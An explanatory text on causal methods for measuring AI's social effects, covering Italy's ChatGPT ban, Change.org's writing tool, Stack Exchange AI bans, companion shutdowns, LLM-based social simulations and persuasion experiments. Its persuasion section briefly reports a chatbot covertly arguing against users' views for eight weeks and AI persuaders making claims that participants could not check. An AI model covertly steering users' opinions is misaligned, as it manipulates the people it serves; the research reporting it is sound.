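Governments and companies sometimes make a technology available to some people but not others. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 while the rest of Europe kept it, and the petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to Americans eleven weeks before Australians. Researchers can use natural experiments like these without paying anyone to quit or needing the company's help. But the countries weren't chosen at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Researchers usually address this by comparing how much each group changed.

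### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a chatbot launches in country A but not in country B, and surveys measure loneliness before and after the launch:

| | Lonely before | Lonely after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (chatbot) | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Country B (no chatbot) | 15% | 19% | +4 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in A minus the change in B, or 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points. With $\bar{Y}$ as the average outcome,

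$$\hat{\tau}=(\bar{Y}_{A,\text{after}}-\bar{Y}_{A,\text{before}})-(\bar{Y}_{B,\text{after}}-\bar{Y}_{B,\text{before}})$$

If we looked only at A, we would attribute the whole 6-point rise in loneliness to the chatbot, although loneliness also rose in the country where nobody had the chatbot. Comparing the two countries only after the launch would give a difference of 7 points, but the difference was already 5 points before the launch.

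The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot, loneliness in A would also have risen by 4 points, to 24%. Nobody can observe whether that is true. The estimate also depends on whether the rise is measured in points or as a proportion. Loneliness in B rose by 4 points, which was about 27% of its starting level. If loneliness in A would have risen by the same proportion without the chatbot, it would have reached 25.3%, and the chatbot added only 0.7 points.

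Researchers usually check whether outcomes in the groups rose and fell together in earlier years. They may also rerun the analysis with a false, earlier launch date, which should show no effect. They can also build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of several comparison countries that tracked A closely in the past. Passing these tests makes the assumption more believable, but outcomes in two countries that matched for years can still diverge in the month of the launch for some other reason.

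### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started in 2004 and spread through American colleges before opening to the general public in 2006, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook reached colleges with a long-running survey of student health. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet.

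Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and more of them said that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder. Braghieri and colleagues think this was mainly because Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

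Unlike paying people to quit, this design can measure the effect of starting to use Facebook. It also captures effects on students who never joined, because a whole college got access at about the same time. However, the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the Facebook of 2004 to 2006 had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The result may therefore not apply to later versions.

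The main remaining worry is the order of the launch, because Facebook began at Harvard and reached less selective colleges later. If anxiety was already rising faster at selective colleges, the method would wrongly attribute some of that rise to Facebook. The method does subtract fixed differences, so the result would not be biased if Harvard students had always been more anxious than community college students.

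### An AI writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. After a trial period, all writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got it in October, and Australians got it in late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Their main estimates compare the eleven weeks when only Australia lacked the tool with the 65 weeks before the trial began.

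The petitions' text changed a lot:

| Feature of the text | Before the tool | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 |
| Variety of vocabulary (share of distinct words per 50-word stretch) | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Average similarity between petitions (from −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.06 |

Petition titles had mostly used plain verbs such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more common. Independent raters also scored petitions written with access to the tool 0.96 SD higher on writing quality and 0.86 SD higher on persuasiveness.

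But the petitions were no more successful. The researchers checked whether each petition got at least one comment within 30 days and whether it reached ten signatures, both low thresholds that most petitions miss. The share with a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The share with ten signatures didn't improve either. The data therefore fit a moderate harm, no effect or a small benefit, but not the large benefit one might expect from the raters' scores.

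Corpus and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The tool may improve the prose without adding substance, readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or people who put less work into a petition may do less to promote it. Better-written petitions tended to do better before the tool, but afterwards this link weakened or reversed. That would fit the third explanation if good writing used to signal that the author would also press friends to sign.

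The researchers knew which countries had the tool but not who used it, so their estimates average over people who used it and people who ignored it, much like an intention-to-treat effect. Their classifier suggested that AI wrote over half of the petitions in the countries with access. If exactly half were written with the tool, correcting for non-compliance would double the estimated fall in comments to 5 points, with an interval from −12.7 to +2.7. But that correction assumes that the tool has no effect on petitions written without it, which is doubtful because petitions compete for the same readers, who may pay less attention to all of them once many sound alike.

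Australians could still write a petition in ChatGPT and paste it in, so the study measures what a built-in tool adds when a general chatbot is also available, rather than what AI adds compared with no AI at all.

A second analysis followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Among those who got the tool between the two, the odds of a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. The odds also fell by about 18% among people who had the tool for neither petition, and they fell most, by 34%, among people who had it for both. The 18% fall was not statistically significant, but it is hard to distinguish from the 25% fall. The comparison groups therefore don't really support the researchers' reading of the 25% fall as a sign that AI access goes with worse outcomes.

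Australia is also the only comparison country in the main analysis, so anything unusual there would distort the result. Its national referendum on 14 October 2023, for example, could have changed how readily Australians engaged with petitions. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, so a purely Australian explanation is less likely. The researchers couldn't see how Facebook or Change.org promoted petitions. They also couldn't use difference-in-differences to study how many people wrote petitions, because those numbers had not moved in parallel before the launch. A forecast from past trends suggested no clear change in the number of people writing petitions.

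### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italians couldn't reach ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024)). Economists soon compared Italian software developers with developers elsewhere in Europe. In the first results, published in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the Italians' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

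The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reports more mixed results: less experienced developers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones produced less on routine tasks. A separate analysis in *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The first figure of 50% is unreliable because the findings for the same four weeks differ so much.

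Many Italians got round the ban, most simply with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52.2 percentage points higher than in the synthetic control, and over the working week it averaged 20.6 points higher. (These must be points on a relative index, since VPNs can't have made up half of all Italian searches.) More Italians also used Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network. The VPN searches died down within days, probably because people had found a way round the ban.

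*Beyond Code* explains that evasion of Italy's ChatGPT ban makes the measured effect too small, because the Italian average includes people who still had access. The average also includes developers who had never used ChatGPT.

The correction for non-compliance wouldn't give a reliable figure here, because the ban probably affected even the people who got round it. A developer who spends Monday morning setting up a VPN writes less code that day, even if she has ChatGPT again by lunchtime. Some of the initial fall may therefore reflect time spent getting round the ban. Because only Italy was affected, the studies also can't fully separate the ban's effects from those of anything else that happened there that week. And losing a tool overnight differs from never having had it, for the same reasons that quitting for two weeks is not the reverse of starting.

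### Communities that banned AI answers

Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities on subjects from programming to cooking. Within about four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 18 of them had banned AI-generated answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of these with 85 similar communities that had no ban.

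After a ban, people asked 13% more questions, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of roughly 16%. The number of answers per question didn't change significantly. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, where questions rose by about a quarter and the share with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 6.7 points.

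Ma and colleagues argue that askers valued the promise of a human reply, while answerers lost a tool that had saved them time. Questions in the non-technical communities also became longer and more subjective, so they may have taken longer to answer. This change probably matters, because the researchers' detection software flagged only 3.6% of answers as AI-written. Unless the software missed most AI-written answers, removing them could hardly explain the loss of a fifth of the prompt accepted answers.

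The overall result depends on the statistical method. Because the bans began on different dates, a standard regression partly compares communities that banned AI later with those that had already banned it. This can bias the estimate if the effects change over time. When the researchers used a method that compares each community only with those that had not yet banned AI, the overall effects shrank to a 7% increase in questions and a 2.3-point drop in prompt accepted answers, neither statistically significant. The effects in non-technical communities remained, at about 18% and 11.4 points.

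Communities also chose whether to ban AI, and volunteers energetic enough to agree on a ban and enforce it may have been improving their sites in other ways. Communities typically had only about five weeks of data between ChatGPT's release and their ban, which left little time to check for parallel trends. Some of the extra questions may have come from people who would otherwise have asked in a community without a ban. Each of those questions would count twice, as a gain for communities with a ban and a loss for those without one.

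Earlier work by Wang and Zheng, which mostly covered the programming site Stack Overflow, found fewer questions and answers after a ban. The findings may disagree because the studies covered different subjects. The bans removed AI answers from the sites, but people could still ask ChatGPT directly, so the bans can't show what the sites would look like if ChatGPT had never existed.

### University courses before and after ChatGPT

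Most students got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so there is no university without it for comparison. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares courses at one American university. If students use AI to do their work for them, grades should rise more in courses that rely on essays and problem sets than in those that rely on supervised exams.

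The researchers used a language model to read each course's 2019 syllabus and calculate how much of the final grade came from work that students could do out of the instructor's sight. They chose 2019 because instructors may have changed their assessments later in response to the pandemic or to ChatGPT. The main analysis covers 1,391 courses and about 123,000 students from 2016 to 2025.

The pandemic makes it hard to choose a "before". From 2020 to 2022, grades in courses with only unsupervised work fell by 0.060 points on the four-point scale, compared with grades in courses with none. If that gap would have closed by 2023 without ChatGPT, the right comparison is with the years before the pandemic, and the estimated effect of ChatGPT is 0.010 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the gap would have lasted, the right comparison is with the pandemic years, and the effect is 0.071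 points, which is statistically significant. For a share $\lambda$ of the gap that would have lasted,

$$\text{effect}\approx 0.010+0.060\,\lambda$$

The data can't determine $\lambda$, so Zumel Dumlao and colleagues report both ends of the range and conclude that there is no robust effect on average grades. They rule out an increase above 0.11 points, which is less than half the step from B− to B. They also note that A grades were already becoming more common before ChatGPT in courses with more unsupervised work, which is a reason to doubt the parallel trends assumption.

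Two earlier studies found that AI did raise grades. Hausman and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 at an Israeli university, and Chirikov estimated a rise of 0.12 points on the four-point scale at a public university in Texas. These estimates are mostly statistically indistinguishable from the new ones, so the three studies differ more in whether they treat such an effect as worrying than in how large they find it to be.

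Grades can stay stable even if students learn less than before. Instructors may have marked take-home work more strictly or graded on a curve, which would hide any advantage from AI. If ChatGPT changed learning equally in all courses, the comparison would also cancel that effect, just as comparing two versions of a chatbot cancels the effect they share.

### When an AI companion disappears

Companies sometimes withdraw or change a chatbot that users have grown attached to. Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023. OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and some users described losing a friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms, from complete shutdowns to new limits on what users could say.

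For 19 of these events, they analysed 7.1 million posts and comments in Reddit forums about the affected products. They used each forum's previous 90 days to predict the next 14, adjusting for what was happening in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Software then classified each post by whether its language suggested distress.

On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% straight after a disruption. The odds rose by 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts. These are relative changes, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, so this result is less certain than the one for anxiety.

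Suicidal expression increased more when a change took away something users relied on to keep the relationship going. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations. But it is hard to separate four risk factors with only 19 events, and companies that offer help may also differ in other ways.

Unless users had lost access completely, the researchers generally included a disruption only if a negative reaction to it was documented. This makes the average reaction look worse than it would across all product changes. The mix of people posting may also have changed, since upset users have more reason to write that week and contented ones may stay silent. The software looks for words and phrases typical of forums about depression or suicide, so it could misread a post about a company "killing" a chatbot. The study can't show whether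 more people became ill or attempted suicide.

Even a perfect measure of this distress wouldn't show whether the companion had been good or bad for people. Suppose a man's loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be 50 if he had never had a companion. In one case, the companion lowers his loneliness to 40, and losing the companion raises it to 55. In another, the companion raises his loneliness to 60, and losing the companion raises it to 75. Researchers who start measuring his loneliness shortly before the shutdown will find a 15-point rise in both cases, although the companion helped him in the first and harmed him in the second. Similarly, smokers become irritable when they run out of cigarettes, but that doesn't mean smoking had made them calmer than non-smokers.

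Losing a companion suddenly also differs from taking a planned break. The ChatGPT users who became slightly less lonely during two weeks without AI had agreed to stop, were paid for it and knew they could go back. None of this is true for a user whose companion is suddenly withdrawn. That user's distress is a real harm, but the company caused it by withdrawing the companion, so the relevant comparison is with a world in which the company had kept it running.

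## Can a simulation stand in for the world without the AI?

Researchers can rerun a simulation as often as they like, changing one thing each time, to see both outcomes for the same simulated person. They can't do this with real events, such as rerunning April 2023 with ChatGPT still available in Italy. Some researchers send automated accounts, or bots, onto a real platform to act out the histories of real users. Others have language models play all the people in an artificial community.

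### Bots that copy real viewers

Critics have accused YouTube's recommender system, the software that suggests what to watch next, of leading people towards extreme videos. Someone who watches a lot of far-right videos may do so because YouTube suggests them or because he likes them, and researchers can't tell which from his viewing record. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes by experiment in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

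The researchers took sequences of 120 videos from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Only about 1% of these sequences consisted mostly of far-right news, so the researchers over-sampled them. The main experiment used 93 far-right sequences and 32 centrist ones.

For each history, four bots with clean accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. A control bot then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history. The other three each chose their next 60 videos by a different rule. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

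Each video got a partisan score based on its channel, with zero as the centre and higher scores further right. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{person}}-y_{\text{rule}}$$

where $y_{\text{person}}$ is the score of the control bot's videos and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the score of a rule-following bot's videos. If a person's own videos averaged 0.15 and the top suggestions averaged 0.05, the preference would be 0.10.

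The four bots watched similar videos for centrists, but for far-right viewers, all three rules led to more moderate videos than the person had watched. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened this gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty more would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the partisan scores.

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

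Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. Because real people don't choose blindly, it is safer to conclude only that following the recommendations blindly leads to milder videos. Suppose the sidebar always offers 27 moderate videos and three far-right ones, and a man always clicks on one of the three. A bot choosing at random would pick a far-right video only a tenth of the time, so the method would attribute most of his far-right viewing to preference. But he might never have found those videos without the sidebar. His history doesn't show what he would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations, because he was choosing from them throughout.

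The result also applies only to YouTube as it was in early 2023. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier version, which prompted many of the accusations. Other platforms may differ. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to the researchers' bots skewed Republican. The researchers compared this skew with what the bots would have seen if engagement alone had driven the recommendations.

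Bots have no opinions to change, so they can't show how the videos affect viewers. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, people chose up to five videos from a modified version of YouTube's recommendations. Some got suggestions that mostly matched the politics of the last video they had watched, while others got a balanced mix. The type of suggestions made little difference to polarisation, at least in a single session.

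### Language models as the users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social network of 500 users. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each user from a persona, a short description based on a real person's answers to a US election survey. At each step, one user saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from other accounts. The user could then repost something, write about a news story or follow someone new.

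After 10,000 steps, only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, and the top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. Strongly partisan users had slightly more followers than others (a correlation of 0.11). The researchers then tested six changes to the platform, running each one five times:

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of popular ones | Largest following fell from 203 users to 56, but partisan users gained influence |
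| Less-reposted posts favoured | Attention somewhat more equal |
| More posts from the other party | Little change |
| Empathetic and well-reasoned posts favoured | Cross-party follows rose to about 13%, and partisan users lost influence, but attention was slightly more concentrated |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | More following and reposting, but little change in who had influence |
| Biographies hidden | Little change |

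Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems of social media may come more from its basic structure, in which emotional reposting determines who gains followers, than from algorithms. But their original platform already had a simple algorithm that filled half of each feed with popular posts, and removing it made attention much more equal. Their argument is stronger for political segregation, which persisted under every change they tested.

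But that segregation may have come from the personas. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) used the same simulation framework but removed statements about which party a user supported, how they had voted, and which politicians and groups they loved or hated. With the full personas, almost nobody followed anyone from the other party. Without those statements, cross-party follows approached the 21.5% another study found among US legislators on Twitter. The simulated users still had an ideology and a list of issues they cared about.

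The researchers tentatively suggest that people answering surveys give opinions on subjects they rarely think about, while a language model acts on each opinion in its persona as if it were an instruction. No version of the personas matched all the real-world data. Removing only the loves and hates from the personas brought the simulated users' feelings about the parties into line with the survey, but they still followed almost nobody from the other side.

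A simulation's results can also depend on its technical settings. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that the difference in activity between algorithmic and chronological feeds depended partly on settings such as how many actions a simulated user could take at each step.

### Was it necessary, or was it sufficient?

Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, argue that a simulation which merely looks realistic can't tell a platform what a policy would do. They propose using simulations to estimate two probabilities, an approach they borrow from research on whether climate change caused particular weather events. One is the probability of necessity, introduced earlier for the family of a chatbot user who had a psychotic episode. The other is the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that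 introducing a cause would produce the outcome in a case where both were absent. If the cause never prevents the outcome and there is no confounding,

$$\text{probability of sufficiency}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_1$ is the risk with the cause and $p_0$ the risk without it.

In the psychosis example, the risk was 6 in 10,000 with the chatbot and 4 in 10,000 without it. Of the 9,996 people who would have stayed well without the chatbot, two have an episode with it, so the probability of sufficiency is about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The chatbot was necessary for a third of its users' episodes. The family wants to know that one-third figure, while someone deciding whether to start using the chatbot would care more about the 1 in 5,000.

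Goyal and colleagues give the example of a bot that replies to the first uncivil message in an online discussion. Suppose researchers simulate 1,000 discussions, and 300 turn into severe harassment without the bot but only 80 do with it. If the bot never makes things worse, it prevents severe harassment in 220 discussions. Those 220 are among the 920 that avoid severe harassment with the bot, so the probability that removing it is sufficient for harassment is 220/920, or 0.24. They are also among the 300 that turn into severe harassment without the bot, so the probability that its absence was necessary for the harassment is 220/300, or 0.73.

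Goyal and colleagues recommend the probability of sufficiency to platform designers who want to know whether an intervention works reliably. But the 0.24 figure is relevant to a designer who is considering removing the bot. A designer who is considering adding it would want to know how often it would keep a discussion civil that would otherwise turn nasty, which is 0.73. The 0.24 is low mainly because 700 of the 1,000 discussions stay civil with or without the bot.

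On a real platform, moderators tend to step in where trouble has already started, which causes confounding. A simulation avoids this because the researcher decides where the bot appears. The assumption that the bot never makes things worse is harder to defend, because some people may find its replies patronising. If the bot sometimes backfires, the formulas give only lower limits. Researchers can check for backfiring by running each discussion many times with the bot and many times without it, which no real trial can do. This would reveal harm that an average hides.

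But all these figures describe the simulated world, and Goyal and colleagues want researchers to say so. If 12% of real discussions, rather than the simulated 30%, would turn nasty without the bot, and 8% still did with it, the probability of sufficiency would be 0.04 instead of 0.24.

### Do simulated people react like real ones?

Language models can imitate people's survey answers fairly well when given enough information. The computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated people from two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 83% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 74%. On economic games, the interview-based simulations scored 66%.

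Other results are less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models given detailed information about a person simulated that person only slightly better than models given none. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

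A simulation can give realistic answers and still estimate harm badly, because the estimate depends on the difference between two sets of answers. Suppose real people average 50 on a loneliness scale with a chatbot and 48 without it. A simulation that gives 49 in both cases is off by only one point each time, but it misses the two-point difference entirely.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this kind of error on a large scale. They used three language models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries from an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. On a 100-point scale, the models' answers for each person were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by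 about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

When the researchers showed the models real answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The simulations also linked beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 among those simulated by one of the models. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to real answers. All three models were also small and older, so current models may do better.

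Simulations have done better at ranking interventions. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Such predictions are useful for choosing which of ten warning messages to test on people, but less useful for determining whether a chatbot's effect on loneliness is 0.05 or 0.10 standard deviations.

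### Predicting the result first

A simulation is more convincing if it also reproduces the effect of a real experiment. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, attempted this with 13,835 simulated users of X. Adding two news posts to each 40-post feed raised the news share of users' likes, comments, reposts and follows by 6.55 percentage points. This was a ratio of 1.33 points for every one-point increase in the feed's news share. Adding four posts gave a ratio of 1.11. In an earlier experiment with real people on YouTube, it was 1.36.

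The match is encouraging, but the YouTube experiment measured what people watched, and its result was already known. There is also no comparable human test of the simulation's most striking finding, that moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced about seven times as many reactions to news as placing them at random. Even in an unaltered feed, the simulated users gave 70% of their reactions to the top three posts. Real people also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts at once and may give too much weight to the earliest ones.

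Li and colleagues say a strong test would generate the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people. This would stop researchers from adjusting personas and settings until the simulation matches the human results. It would also prevent the model from repeating a published result, which is a risk when researchers recreate a well-known experiment, as *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) does with one on voter turnout.

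One correct prediction would not be enough, because a coin flip gets the direction of an effect right half the time. The chance of getting ten out of ten right by luck is about 1 in 1,000. The simulator should also predict the size of each effect, and the test should include some changes that turn out to do nothing, because a simulator that exaggerates will tend to find effects everywhere.

### When there is no other way

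For some questions, researchers have little choice but to use a simulation. They can't ethically give people in crisis a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and they can't test a platform that nobody has built. They also can't withdraw AI from an entire society for ten years or rerun the past decade without recommender systems. Small experiments can measure some of the effects involved, but only a model can combine them to represent a whole society in which everyone's behaviour affects everyone else's.

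These are also the cases where nobody can check the answer directly. Researchers can test the same simulator on smaller questions, such as what happens when one town or school loses access for a month, and trust it more if it predicts those results. But success on these tests is weaker evidence the more the simulated world differs from anything they have tested. The difference is especially large for a simulated 2026 without chatbots, because the language models used to simulate its inhabitants would have been trained partly on text written after chatbots spread.

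## Does AI change minds more than people do?

When people are paid to take part in text conversations, current AI systems change their minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. The effect looks much smaller in ordinary use. When a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against its users' views on an economic policy, those views moved about a tenth as far as they did after one openly persuasive conversation.

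### Older models were about level with people

Until 2025, the evidence suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 SD, and the p-value of 0.53 implies a margin of error of about 0.06 SD either way.

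The estimates behind that average varied widely. About three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so people were clearly more persuasive than AI in some studies and less persuasive in others. The studies also differed in design. Seven of the 12 estimates compared single written messages, with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 as the AI in five of them, and the other five involved a conversation. Two estimates measured how persuasive readers thought a message was, rather than whether it persuaded them.

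Hölbling and colleagues found that the choice of model, the format and the subject together explained 82% of the differences between studies, although none of the three was significant alone. With only 12 estimates, a formula with several factors can fit that well by chance. Their search ended in May 2025, so the result covers only older models.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere then compared newer models with much more skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told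 the participants whether their partner was human.

A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject instead. People's ratings can drift when they answer the same question twice, and a pleasant chat about anything may leave someone more agreeable. Subtracting the control group's change removes both effects, leaving how much the AI and the human persuaders each changed people's minds. The human persuaders then serve as a second baseline, showing how much the AI added beyond what a person could do.

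The human opponents were ordinary online workers, talented amateurs, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. To find the talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament for 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

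| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points, nearly three times as far as the ordinary workers did and about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

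For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also marked how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and suggested what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again. Their results improved by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. (The AI's lead in the last row comes from an analysis of each experiment separately. In that analysis its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap by about a third.)

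No single person did better than the AI average. The highest estimate for any of the 275 individuals was 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9 in the same analysis. The individual estimates are imprecise, because each debater in the first experiment had fewer than 20 conversations, and the method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average. But an analysis without that adjustment also found no more people who appeared to beat the AI average than chance would produce.

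### More words and more claims

The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write shorter replies and send them more slowly. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, one version of the AI had to write replies of roughly the debaters' length and wait 92 seconds before sending them. That version tied almost exactly with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

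The slower AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. The link between claims and persuasiveness is only a correlation. The limit was randomly assigned, but it changed length, speed and content together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

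Research on conspiracy theories supports the idea that much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the facts it presents. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 3.8 points, compared with 9.1 points for one that could use evidence and openly announced its aim.

The tie makes the medium very important. A person speaking at 150 words a minute can say about 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater took to type 54. An AI speaking aloud would have to talk at about the same speed as its opponent, so much of its advantage might disappear on the phone or at the front door. Canvassers usually work face to face, which may also be why they did no better than the tournament winners in a typed chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also stopped people from pasting in text, to keep out AI-written answers,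 but a real campaigner could paste in a page of prepared arguments.

The experiments may also understate the AI's effect because most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, which may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All the replies came from a language model, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The same may not happen on subjects people care about more, such as immigration.

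### Raising money for charity

People can change their answer on a 100-point attitude scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would give away money. Participants got a £1 bonus, talked to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

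Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was a little over three times as large, although the canvassers' figure is imprecise (1.5 to 11.6 pence). The AI raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points and got larger gifts from those who gave.

Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. Still, the result matters because changing people's attitudes doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which AI conversations moved people to act, for example by signing petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less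 effective at producing political action. They therefore gave the fundraising AI a different instruction, to explain what each donation would achieve.

### How much of the effect lasts?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals a third time, five to ten months after their conversations:

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval |
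|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

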